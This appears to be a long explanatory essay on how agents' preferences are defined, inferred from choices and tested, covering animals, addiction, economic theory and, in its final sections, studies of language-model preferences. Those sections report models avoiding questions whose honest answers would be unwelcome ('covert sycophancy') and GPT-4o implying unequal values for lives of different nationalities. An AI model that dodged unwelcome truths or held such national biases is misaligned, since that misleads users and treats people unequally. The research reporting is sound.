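# How agents' preferences are formed, stored and known to themselves, today and in the far future

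## The question, and what will count as a preference

A preference is, roughly, whatever leads an agent to take one option over another when it cannot have both. Economists infer preferences from what people buy, psychologists ask people to report them, neuroscientists look for them in the firing of neurons, and engineers try to build particular ones into artificial systems. The term "agent" is deliberately broad. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) applies it to anything that interacts with its environment and can usefully be described as pursuing goals, including governments and software as well as people.

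The question, for any creature, living, artificial or imaginary, is what it prefers, how it came to prefer that, where in its body or machinery the preference sits, whether the creature knows, and what follows for the creatures that come after it. A dog prefers meat to lettuce, and a rough story about its ancestors explains why. It is much harder to work out which of the dog's brain circuits carry the ranking, and it is not clear what would show that a dog knows its own tastes. The difficulties are different for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Its developers can read every one of those numbers, but the numbers come without labels. The model will also describe its own preferences in fluent English if asked, but the description may have little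 to do with what the model does.

Nobody wrote down the dog's preferences or, for the most part, the model's. The dog's came from natural selection, in which variants that leave more copies of themselves become a larger share of a population, and a taste for meat evidently helped. The model's came from training, an automatic procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numbers so that its outputs score better on some measure. Knowing a preference, as the term is used here, requires introspection, which means that a creature's report about itself must match what it actually chooses and be caused by the same internal states that cause those choices. A man who works out from his old tickets that he prefers aisle seats is right, but he has inferred it from evidence that a stranger could also use.

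The economist Robin Hanson raised versions of this question in *Our Open Research Questions* (1997), a set of problems he posted to a mailing list whose members cared about nanotechnology, space colonies and copying minds onto computers. He asked how strongly evolutionary pressure will change values, in which direction, and how malleable values already are. He later answered, in *On Evolved Values*, that with enough further evolution our descendants will know quite abstractly that they value having more descendants.

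### Whether the question would outlast us

An agent usually cannot take every action open to it. An arm cannot reach and withdraw at once, and fuel burnt on one journey is gone for the next. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) borrows a question from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that any organism capable of action implicitly faces: "Now what do I do?" Something must determine what an agent does, even if the agent has no neurons, feels no pleasure and is not alive. The natural guess is that something in the agent ranks its options.

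The guess is wrong as a universal claim. A car's airbag fires when a sensor detects sudden deceleration. Spurrett points out that even if we call the sensor's signal a representation, it does not encode a value and nothing compares it with anything else. Some animal behaviour works in a similar way. Some sea slugs eat almost whatever they meet and would eat their own eggs, except that they release a hormone during egg-laying that inhibits feeding. One behaviour shuts off another, without the slug placing a low value on eating its eggs. An engineer could build a whole agent out of such links.

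So the fact that something must settle what the agent does doesn't by itself show that something must rank its options. Some researchers think ranking is necessary. Shizgal and Conover, whose rats traded off electrical stimulation of the brain against sugar solution, held in 1996 that orderly choice is only possible if the animal puts all the competing rewards on one common scale. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that ranking is an efficient way to choose when the environment varies in ways that matter to the organism and the organism has many possible actions with different drawbacks and benefits. The rival design, a fixed order of drives, wastes opportunities. If any amount of water outranks any amount of food, the animal will leave a large meal for a sip of water. Switching between modes, such as foraging and defending a territory, does not remove the problem either, because the animal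 still has to choose among options within a mode and decide when to switch.

This argument is about efficiency, but producing and comparing values also uses resources. Spurrett concedes that no organism does it as comprehensively and consistently as the argument alone implies it should. We should expect capable agents with many options to rank them, but some creatures, or parts of creatures, may have no rankings.

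Another worry is that the concept of preference may itself be flawed. Physicians eventually stopped asking which of the four humours a feverish patient had in excess, though a physician in 1500 might have expected his successors to answer that question better. Minds much more capable than ours may likewise stop asking what an agent prefers. They may find that the question conflates several different things, or that "agent" and "option" are no longer useful divisions of the world, say because minds copy and merge at will. Nobody can rule this out, and the word "preference" already has at least four meanings, which is some evidence for it.

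Medicine abandoned the theory of humours, but fevers still had to be explained and treated. Similarly, if we dropped the word "preference", a creature would still do one of the several things it could have done, and some arrangement inside or around it would still determine which. That arrangement would have a history, and any description the creature gave of itself would match the arrangement or fail to. All this assumes we can still say where one creature ends and the next begins. But the assumption that the arrangement resembles a ranking might not survive. Anyone making forecasts about distant successors would do well to ask what determines their behaviour and to treat a ranking as one possible answer.

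### Four meanings of the word

In the social sciences, a set of preferences is an ordering that says, for any two outcomes, which one the agent values more or whether they tie. A utility function gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. *Aligned with Whom?* notes that every utility function defines an ordering, but some orderings have no utility function. One example is lexicographic preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary sorts words. Someone with this kind of preference might care about safety above all, and about money only to break exact ties in safety. If both quantities vary continuously, no utility function can represent this ordering, because each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to fit the differences in money at that level. The stretches could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there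 are more levels of safety than there are fractions.

The mathematics leaves open what the ordering describes in the world. To say that someone prefers tea to coffee may mean that she is disposed to choose tea, that some state inside her causes her to choose it, that it gives her more pleasure, that she desires it more, or that she judges it to be better. Usually all of these are true together, so one word is enough in ordinary speech.

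Economists have partly classified what might count as a preference. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes three notions of utility, proposed by Robson and Samuelson in 2024, each of which adds a claim to the one before. *Representational* utility is only an analyst's device for describing behaviour. Its purest form is the theory of revealed preference, which works entirely from what people choose. *Substantive* utility exists in the brain as measurable neural activity that drives choice as well as reflecting it. *Hedonic* utility is substantive utility that is also pleasure, an idea that goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Robson and Robalino argue for the substantive notion and are much more tentative about the hedonic one.

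Robson and Robalino's main evidence is an experiment by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz on two monkeys. The experimenters offered each monkey choices between a gamble over amounts of juice and a sure amount, found the sure amount that the monkey treated as equal to each gamble, and used these to work out a utility curve. Then they gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded from neurons that release dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. The firing rates followed roughly the same curve. This is good evidence that something in a monkey's brain tracks the utility inferred from its choices. It is weaker evidence that this signal drives the choices, since neurons could track utility without causing the monkey to choose as it does. Robson and Robalino write only that it "apparently" drives them.

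This scheme leaves out judgements that something is better. Such a judgement may drive choice or have no effect on it, and it need not involve pleasure, which is why the list has four meanings.

### Wanting and liking

Most neuroscientists once thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed this view. The experimenters needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on the animal pursuing anything, so they used facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do apes, monkeys and even rats. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats deprived of it should have stopped licking their lips at sugar. The experimenters removed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the relevant parts of rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or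 pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when the experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths, they reacted just as normal rats do. They could even learn to find a sweet taste disgusting. When experimenters instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly, but their faces suggested that they enjoyed it no more than before.

Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull that dopamine supports, usually in response to a cue that predicts a reward. Liking is the pleasure of the reward when it comes. Wanting in the ordinary sense differs somewhat from both, and *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* treats it separately, as a cognitive desire whose object a person can state.

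People's own reports also support the distinction between wanting and liking, which matters because licking the lips may not measure anything felt. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's reports of wanting a reward but not their reports of liking it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting one. Dopamine's exact role is still disputed. Robson and Robalino note that Schultz emphasises its role in learning, while Berridge emphasises desire. Wanting and liking are separable either way, because the dopamine-depleted rats stopped pursuing rewards but still showed the facial reactions.

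The depleted rats are also hard to fit into the nested scheme. Hedonic utility is meant to be a force that drives choice and is also pleasant, but the rats apparently had the pleasure without the drive. One can keep the nesting by defining "utility" to exclude their pleasure, but then pleasure itself is no longer the innermost of the three notions and becomes a separate thing that often overlaps with what drives choice.

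### Four cases

The meanings of "preference" lead to different conclusions in four cases: a thermostat, a worm choosing its food, an addict who wants a drug without liking it, and a person who thinks it would be better to exercise but stays in bed.

| Case | Disposition to choose | Internal state that drives choice | Felt pleasure or desire | Judgement of what is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Prefers the set temperature | No preference | No sign of any | None |
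| Worm | Prefers the richer food | Not settled | Unknown | None, as far as anyone can tell |
| Addict | Prefers the drug | Prefers the drug | Little or no pleasure, sometimes craving | Often prefers to quit |
| Person in bed | Prefers bed | Bed wins, exercise competes | Prefers bed, for the moment | Prefers exercise |

If a preference is only a disposition, a thermostat has one, and so does nearly everything else. *Agents and Devices* (2018), following Dennett, treats the thermostat as the borderline case. "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" describes a mechanism, "keep the room close to the setting" describes a goal, and the two are about equally simple. A falling stone is better described as a mechanism, because Newton's laws predict its path more easily than a wish to reach the ground does. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a purely reactive network,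 but it is better described by a goal, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than its long list of numbers. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adds harder cases. A broken thermostat that always sends the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as how useful the description is, and the paper argues that for nearly all systems the choice of reference point is arbitrary.

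Looking at how a thermostat works inside gives a clearer answer to whether it has preferences. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) separates goals, which are conditions to maintain, like a range of acceptable temperatures, from preferences, which compare alternatives and never indicate that an outcome is good enough. A thermostat registers temperature but not how good heating would be compared with leaving the heating off, so it would behave the same if the price of fuel tripled. A controller that weighed warmth against the fuel bill would need what psychologists might call an evaluative representation, an internal state that stands for how good an option is to the agent rather than what the option is like. Such a controller would count as having a preference, however simple the rest of it was.

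*Discovering Agents* (2022) asks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences and it knew of the change. A thermostat on the wall fails this test because it would not adapt to a change in the heater. Its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. The same is true of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It produces a policy, meaning a rule from situations to actions, that is frozen once training stops. The frozen policy in general fails the test by itself, while the training process passes. The test is too strict to define agency here, since it would exclude many artificial systems that plainly choose among options. But it is a useful warning that when a simple device seems to want something, the preference may belong to whoever made it.

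The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, found that its choices between two kinds of bacteria were consistent enough to fit a utility function, but the one type of sensory neuron they recorded from did not track the utility of the food the worm chose. On the dispositional meaning of "preference", the choices are enough to show that the worm has preferences. If a preference is an internal state, the question is still open, because some other part of the worm may hold a ranking, or a simple way of steering may produce orderly choices without one.

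Robinson and Berridge propose that addicts come to want a drug more while their liking for it stays level or falls. In their theory, repeated use makes the dopamine system of some vulnerable people react more and more strongly to drug cues. Most of us assume instead that addicts start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to escape withdrawal. If that were the full explanation, the addict would simply prefer relief. Robinson and Berridge object that people relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over, and that cocaine is addictive though its withdrawal symptoms are weak. They do not claim that wanting grows this way in everyone who takes drugs. By the estimate they cite, only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and many heavy users stop by themselves in their thirties or forties.

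One experiment they describe is hard to reconcile with any theory based on feelings. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce pleasure, arousal or any measurable change in heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons delivered placebo and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They may have felt a faint effect that they did not think worth mentioning, but opioid users in a similar study also worked for a dose of morphine that they called placebo, and would not work for actual placebo. An account of these people's preferences that relied on what they felt or judged would have failed to predict their behaviour.

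The person who stays in bed has no brain damage or addiction. She sincerely believes that a run would be better, but she does not go. Someone who infers preferences strictly from choices will say that she prefers bed and is deceiving herself, while someone who identifies preferences with judgements will say that she prefers the run and is weak-willed. These views conflict less if we look for the states that drive choice, because her judgement may be one of them. Suppose she set the alarm, put her shoes by the door and paid for a year at the gym. Then her judgement affects what she does in the evening, but something else, perhaps the warmth of the bed, affects her more in the morning. She has two rankings of the same options, and which one prevails depends on the hour. If her judgement never affects what she does, it is an opinion about exercise rather than a preference.

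### The meaning used from here on

From here on, "preference" means an internal state that ranks options and drives choice, with choices as the main evidence for it. "Revealed preference" means a ranking that an observer infers from choices without making any claim about the agent's internal states. The first definition is close to that of Spurrett, who takes preferences to be states that represent the expected value of outcomes or actions. On his account, these states need not be conscious, may cover only some of the creature's options, and may be more or less consistent.

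Economists have a respectable reason for defining preferences by choices alone, which is that one should not assume more than one needs. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, criticises attempts to find a truer utility behind choices. But his target is the use of people's hedonic experiences to improve economic models, and a state that drives choice need not be an experience. Assuming such states also gives us reason to expect two things that a description of choices alone does not. If utility is neural activity, which is noisy, creatures will sometimes choose the worse option by mistake, and, as Robson and Robalino argue, they will benefit from a utility that adjusts to circumstances so as to discriminate most finely among the options they meet most often. Half of this report's question also makes no sense without internal states, because a preference that is only a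 pattern in behaviour is not stored anywhere in the creature.

A disposition, too, covers choices the creature has not yet faced. But past choices fit many different dispositions, so to decide which one the creature has, we have to look at what produces its choices.

If we defined preference by feeling, we could not answer any question about a creature's preferences without knowing whether it is conscious, which nobody can currently establish for a worm or a machine. We would also make wrong predictions about ordinary people. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, start from the finding that the "decision utilities" people act on routinely overestimate what they later experience. In a study by Schkade and Kahneman, students in Michigan predicted that people in Los Angeles would be considerably more satisfied with life, but students in the two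 places reported about the same satisfaction. Someone who moves to California because of that prediction is acting on decision utility. Defining preference by judgement would limit the subject to creatures that can make judgements. Selection and training also have little effect on a judgement that doesn't change what the creature does.

One drawback of this definition is that it leaves out liking. Under it, the rats without dopamine had no preference for sugar that they could act on, though they evidently still liked it. Anyone who wants to know what is good for a creature, or what we owe it, therefore has to consider what it likes as well as what it prefers, and perhaps also what it judges. The word "drives" also makes the definition hard to satisfy, because to show that a state drives a choice, an experimenter has to change the state, leave the options alone, and see the choice change.

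### What a ranking leaves out

Two neighbours buy their bread at the corner bakery rather than the supermarket. One likes the crust, and the other wants the baker to stay in business. They rank the two shops the same way until a chain buys the bakery and keeps the recipe. The second neighbour then stops going.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field has been too ready to assume that AI systems should serve human preferences. In its account, preference is a thin concept, which conveys that one thing is better than another but not why. People's reasons involve thicker concepts, such as health, beauty or helpfulness, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. People construct their preferences from these values, so someone who knows only the final ranking is badly placed to say how it will extend to new options.

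They add that values do not always combine. Suppose a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may rank neither option above the other without regarding them as equally good. No utility function can represent this preference gap, because a utility function assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

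The best reply comes from their own model of decision, which has three stages. In the first, a separate procedure evaluates the options by each value. The second weighs these evaluations against each other and produces an ordering, leaving some pairs unranked where the values can't be combined. The third acts on that ordering. The ordering is an internal state that ranks options and drives choice, so it is a preference in the sense adopted here. They therefore object only to treating rankings as basic or as always complete, and the definition does neither. The account should also include the baker's welfare and the quality of the crust, as part of how each ranking arose.

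The reply only partly answers the complaint. The three stages are a proposed way of modelling people, not a discovery about brains, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that habit may let a person skip some of them. If people often build a ranking on the spot to suit the context, then the mechanism that builds the ranking, rather than the ranking itself, lasts from one choice to the next, and anyone searching for a stored list of preferences would be looking for the wrong thing. The ranking alone is also not enough to predict what a creature would do with options it has never met. Forecasts about successors mostly concern options that nobody has met yet, so they require knowing the values behind the ranking.

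## Working out the form of an agent's preferences from its choices

An investigator cannot directly observe how an unfamiliar agent ranks its options, but can infer the ranking from the agent's choices. This involves recording the choices, testing whether they are consistent with each other, fitting a model to them, and examining the choices the model predicts wrongly. Economists developed most of this procedure to study shoppers. Biologists and computer scientists have since used it on slime moulds and language models, though it is less clear that these have a ranking to find.

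An agent's ranking of options is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as equally good. It is transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and likewise for ties. When there are finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function, because we can score each option by the number of options the agent likes less.

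### Testing a record of choices

Suppose an agent buys two goods. When their prices are 1 and 2, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2,4), for a total of 10. When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (4,2), also for 10. The first purchase suggests that the agent prefers (2,4) to (4,2), because (4,2) would have cost only 8 at those prices. The second suggests the opposite, because (2,4) would then have cost 8. If the agent always prefers more of either good, no fixed ranking of bundles produces both purchases.

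The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function that always rises with quantity if and only if it contains no conflicts of this kind, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. The agent could have been maximising such a function all along, but many different functions usually fit the same purchases, and the agent need not have anything like them in its head.

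Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad a conflict is. To calculate it, we reduce the agent's budget on each occasion to the same fraction of what it spent, and count a bundle as passed over only if the smaller budget would have bought it with money left over. The index is the largest fraction at which no conflict remains. Here it is 0.8, because with more than 8 to spend the agent could still have bought the other bundle and had money left over. Loosely, the agent behaves as if it wasted up to a fifth of its budget.

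Passing the test means little if the test is easy. An agent that spent the whole 10 each time but picked a random point on each budget would contradict itself only one time in nine, so we learn almost nothing from two consistent purchases. A failure may mean only that the agent's tastes changed between purchases or that the investigator described the options too coarsely. If the agent was buying for guests the second time, then (4,2) for guests and (4,2) for itself are different options, and its choices do not conflict.

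### Choices between gambles

Most actions have uncertain results, so choosing between them means choosing between gambles. An agent maximises expected utility if it ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent ranks gambles this way exactly when its ranking is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it ranks some gamble between A and C equal to B. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

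The theorem also gives the investigator a way to measure utility. Set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7. Stauffer and his colleagues used the same idea to measure monkeys' utility for juice. These numbers show more than the order of the agent's preferences, since they also show that B is closer to A than to C. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

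Real agents may not meet the conditions. For instance, people misjudge high and low probabilities and react more strongly to losses than to gains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use such findings to argue against models in which people maximise utility apart from random errors.

### Fitting scores to noisy choices

An agent that faces the same choice twice may choose differently, so investigators usually fit a model that predicts how often it will choose each option. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option has a score, and the agent chooses an option with score a over one with score b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 1.1 points gives odds of about three to one. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. A sensible investigator leaves some pairs of options out of the fit and checks whether the scores predict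 the agent's choices between them.

These scores measure the strength of a preference only relative to the noise in the agent's choices, so an agent that cares a great deal but chooses carelessly may look the same as one that cares little and chooses carefully. Choices also depend on beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models diagnose patients from their records, with the option of deferring the decision. Suppose a model must decide whether a patient is ill, and it diagnoses illness. If it assigns illness a probability of 20 per cent, it is behaving as if a missed case were at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigns a probability of 50 per cent, the same diagnosis implies only that a missed case is at least as bad.

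Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model separately for the probability that the patient was ill, then looked for the costs that best explained its diagnoses. They found substantial but imperfect consistency. The method relies on a model's reports of its beliefs to infer its preferences, although asking for the probabilities in other ways did not change the results much.

### Rankings that a single number misses

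The person who ranks jobs by safety and uses money only to break exact ties has a complete and transitive ranking, but no utility function represents it. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete and transitive ranking of such options has a continuous utility function if sufficiently small changes to two options never overturn a strict preference between them. Her ranking fails this condition. Between two equally safe jobs she takes the one that pays 1,000 more, but she switches to the other if the better-paid job becomes even slightly more dangerous.

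No finite record of choices can establish that someone ranks safety above any amount of money, because she could make the same choices if she gave safety an enormous but finite weight. An investigator can offer her more and more money to accept smaller and smaller risks, but if she always refuses, her refusals show only a minimum for that weight.

Preference gaps are easier to find. Suppose an agent judges jobs by interest and pay, and prefers one job to another only if it is better on one scale and no worse on the other. Job A scores 3 for interest and 1 for pay, and job B scores 1 for interest and 3 for pay, so the agent prefers neither. It might regard them as tied, or it might have no ranking of them at all. To find out, we can compare B with A+, a slightly better version of A that scores 3.5 for interest and 1.5 for pay. If A and B were tied, the agent would prefer A+ to B, because any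 improvement breaks a tie. But A+ still pays less than B, so the agent prefers neither of those two either. It therefore has a preference gap between A and B. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

An agent that has to choose will take something even if its preferences have a gap. The sign of a gap is that the agent reliably takes A+, an improved version of A, over A, but chooses between A+ and B as haphazardly as between A and B. This is good evidence but not proof, since unlike things may be harder to compare. Experiments that don't include an improvement can't distinguish a gap from a tie. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness by the total probability a model gives to the labels on offer. It predicts that an indifferent model will split its probability evenly between the labels, but a model with a gap might do the same.

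Some agents change how they rank the same options as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days, and must choose between 80 on day 8 and 70 on day 7. On day 0, the larger reward is worth 80/9, or about 8.9, and the smaller is worth 70/8, or about 8.8, so the agent prefers to wait for the 80. On day 1 the two are worth the same, and after that the agent prefers the smaller reward. On day 7 the 80 is worth 40 and the 70 is worth 70, so the agent takes the 70. An agent that instead multiplied value by a fixed fraction for each day of delay would never reverse its preference, because each passing day would raise the value of both rewards in the same proportion.

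This example is adapted from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, who call this kind of discounting hyperbolic. They distinguish a naive agent, which expects its future self to stick to the present plan, from a sophisticated one, which foresees the reversal and avoids temptation where it can. A sophisticated agent may take a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop. An investigator who assumed the agent had no such bias might conclude that it likes long walks. Evans and colleagues therefore infer an agent's biases and preferences together.

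That helps only if the investigator has some idea of which biases to expect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out some absurd ones, such as that people are trying to get what they want least and failing. An investigator therefore cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it by looking at its choices alone, and also needs to know something about how the agent works or what it can do.

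### What the preference is about

A fitted ranking may predict well and still mislead if the investigator is wrong about what the agent is ranking. For example, a nurse who refuses to falsify a patient's record may care about the outcome, accurate hospital records. In that case she would falsify one record if this stopped a colleague from falsifying three. If she still refuses, her preference may be about her own acts. Or she may care about whole histories, meaning how things came about as well as how they ended, and object to a record that is accurate only because two errors cancelled out. Her preference may also depend on her own position, so that she minds about this record because the patient is hers, while the nurse on the next ward has a preference of the same form about a different patient.

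All four would lead her to refuse today, so telling them apart requires choices that vary one thing at a time. The differences matter a great deal for predicting behavior. Two agents that both want the world to contain more music can cooperate, but two that each want to be the richest cannot both succeed, even if they are exact copies. Preferences about histories are also hard to express in the usual formalism of reinforcement learning because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a reward that depends only on the current state cannot capture a preference that extends over time.

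### The money-pump argument

Some theorists expect capable agents to end up with a utility function whatever preferences they start with. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds A, it will pay a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then holds A again but is three pennies poorer, and a trader can repeat the process until the agent runs out of money.

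An agent with a preference gap can lose as well. Suppose it holds A+, the improved version of job A, and doesn't object to swapping A+ for B or B for A. After both swaps it holds A, which it considers worse than A+. Similar schemes exploit agents that violate independence. According to this argument, a capable agent would notice such losses and fix its preferences, or rivals without the defect would displace it, until only agents that maximise expected utility remained.

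Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with recent critics of this view, among them Thornley, Petersen and Bales, that a rational agent need not have a utility function. The agent with a gap can protect itself by never taking an option that is worse than one it has turned down. Once it has given up A+ for B, it refuses to swap B for A, because A is worse than A+. It ends up with B, which it doesn't regard as worse than anything it could have had.

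The rule doesn't seem to make the agent worse off, provided that its preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has. Suppose the rule made the agent refuse something better than what it now holds. The refused option would have to be worse than something the agent had turned down earlier. By transitivity, what the agent now holds would also be worse than that earlier option, so the rule would already have stopped the agent from taking it. If the current option can disappear, the agent also needs some foresight.

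The argument against cycles still holds, because an agent with a cycle can follow the rule and avoid the loss only by refusing swaps that its own ranking favours. The agent with a gap needs a memory to follow the rule, since whether it accepts A in exchange for B can depend on whether it once turned down A+. An agent that traded often and forgot nothing might close more and more of its open comparisons in this way and come to look, from outside, like an agent with a complete ranking. So we have reason to expect that capable agents will avoid obvious losses, particularly where somebody stands to gain from them, but we don't have a proof that they must rank everything.

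### Where choices mislead

Another defence of the agent that pays to go round in circles is that it likes trading. But a similar defence works for any behaviour, because any behaviour maximises the function that assigns a utility of 1 to the complete history it produces and 0 to every other history. So if utility may depend on whole histories, every agent, and even a stone, has a utility function. The claim that an agent maximises utility has content only once we restrict what utility can depend on, for instance to what the agent holds at the end. In practice, we can guard against empty explanations by testing whether the function predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. A function that rewards only what has already happened fails this test, because it doesn't predict any later choices.

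Changing the set of options can also change how an agent appears to rank them. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested this on *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled slime mould with no brain. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes the experiment. One food contained 3 per cent oatmeal and lay in darkness, while the other contained 5 per cent but lay under bright light, which harms the mould. The moulds went to each about equally often. Then Latty and Beekman added a third food with only 1 per cent oatmeal, also in darkness. The moulds mostly ignored it, but about 80 per cent now went to the 3 per cent food and about 20 per cent to the lit one.

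If each option has a fixed value, adding a poor option should not affect the choice between two better ones. Latty and Beekman concluded that the mould compares its options with each other and attaches no intrinsic value to them. If that is right, there may be no stored score for each food, and scores fitted to choices between two foods would mispredict choices among three. Testing the mould only on pairs could not have revealed this. But *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that, in some situations, adding a poor option does not affect how colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choose between better nests.

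Until recently nearly all the evidence on animals came from laboratories. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) offered wild swamp wallabies in an Australian forest two foods that the wallabies liked equally. The researchers put a third food under wire mesh, where the wallabies could smell it but not eat it. This food was nutritionally similar to one of the first two, and in paired tests the wallabies had clearly preferred it to both. Its presence made the wallabies more likely to switch away from the similar food. But when the researchers removed the mesh, the wallabies chose the third food least often. The researchers suspect that three options were too many for the wallabies to process.

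The set of options may itself give the animal information, so these choices may not be irrational. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can choose intransitively and can respond to seemingly irrelevant options. The foods available now may indicate what will be available soon. A poor food nearby might mean that it is worth waiting for a better one, or that it is not. The animal's preference for food over time would then be consistent, and the investigator would be wrong to treat "this food" as the same option with and without the poor food nearby. If decoys matter because of what they indicate, an animal with long experience of decoys that indicate nothing should stop responding to them.

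The order of the options can also decide a language model's answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether it would rather receive 3,000 dollars or a car, and it picked whichever they listed first. At 10,000 dollars it took the money in either order, and at 1,000 dollars it took the car. They infer that the model picks the first option when it is indifferent. In support, they show that a utility function predicts models' other choices better when they average the answers over both orders, which turns such cases into even splits.

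The averaging is sensible, but the model may have a preference gap between the car and the money rather than being indifferent. The small-improvement test could help distinguish the two. If GPT-4o still picked whichever option came first when the money was raised from $3,000 to $3,100, and then to $3,500, but always chose $3,100 over $3,000, indifference would be a poor explanation.

### Language models that have to do what they choose

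In the main early study of preferences across many language models, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 imagined outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When GPT-4o chose between 1,000 dollars now and more money up to five years later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers much better than a curve with a fixed discount rate. Because one option was always immediate, this shows the shape of the discounting but not whether the model would reverse its choice as a date approached.

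The fitted utilities also implied trade-offs that no single answer would have shown. GPT-4o's implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure depends on a curve fitted to the model's answers about different numbers of lives. All the utilities also rest on stated preferences about events that the model's answers would not cause. As a partial check, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

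In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies, of which the most capable were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model saw two tasks, named the one it wanted on the first line of its reply, and then had to do it. In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. In another, they chose between two questions in the style of the website Quora, and in a third, between two professional tasks from a benchmark called GDPval. The researchers cut off the GDPval answers after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), but the models did not know this would happen.

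Having to do the task is a consequence for the model, as a wage or a bill is for a person, only if the model cares which task it does, and whether it cares is the question at issue. The design does at least rule out a model that names one task and then does another. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose and make no claim about internal states.

They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position, so that a model's habit of picking the first or second option would not distort the scores. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two professional tasks by odds of 257 to 1, other things being equal. Models that reason at length before answering were much less prone to this habit on average. The researchers report the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

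The models shared several preferences. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task needed equally long answers. They avoided obscene questions, which were 463 points less attractive than otherwise similar ones, so a model would pick the obscene one about one time in fifteen. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which were 310 points less attractive, so a model would pick one about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because a model that once flattered its users may now avoid questions where it would have to disappoint them. Among professional tasks, the models liked scientific and technical work best and real estate least.

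Nearly every model's favourite questions were what the researchers call leisure questions. To make these, the researchers let models write about whatever they liked, then had another model invent a question that each piece of writing might answer. The models preferred these questions to requests to explain concepts or fix technical problems. But the leisure questions were also the only ones in that comparison written by a language model, so the models may have been drawn to something in the wording. Telling the question-writing model to imitate the casual style of real users reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Labels raise a similar problem throughout, since a preference for "real estate" tasks to go away may be about some other feature that those tasks tend to share.

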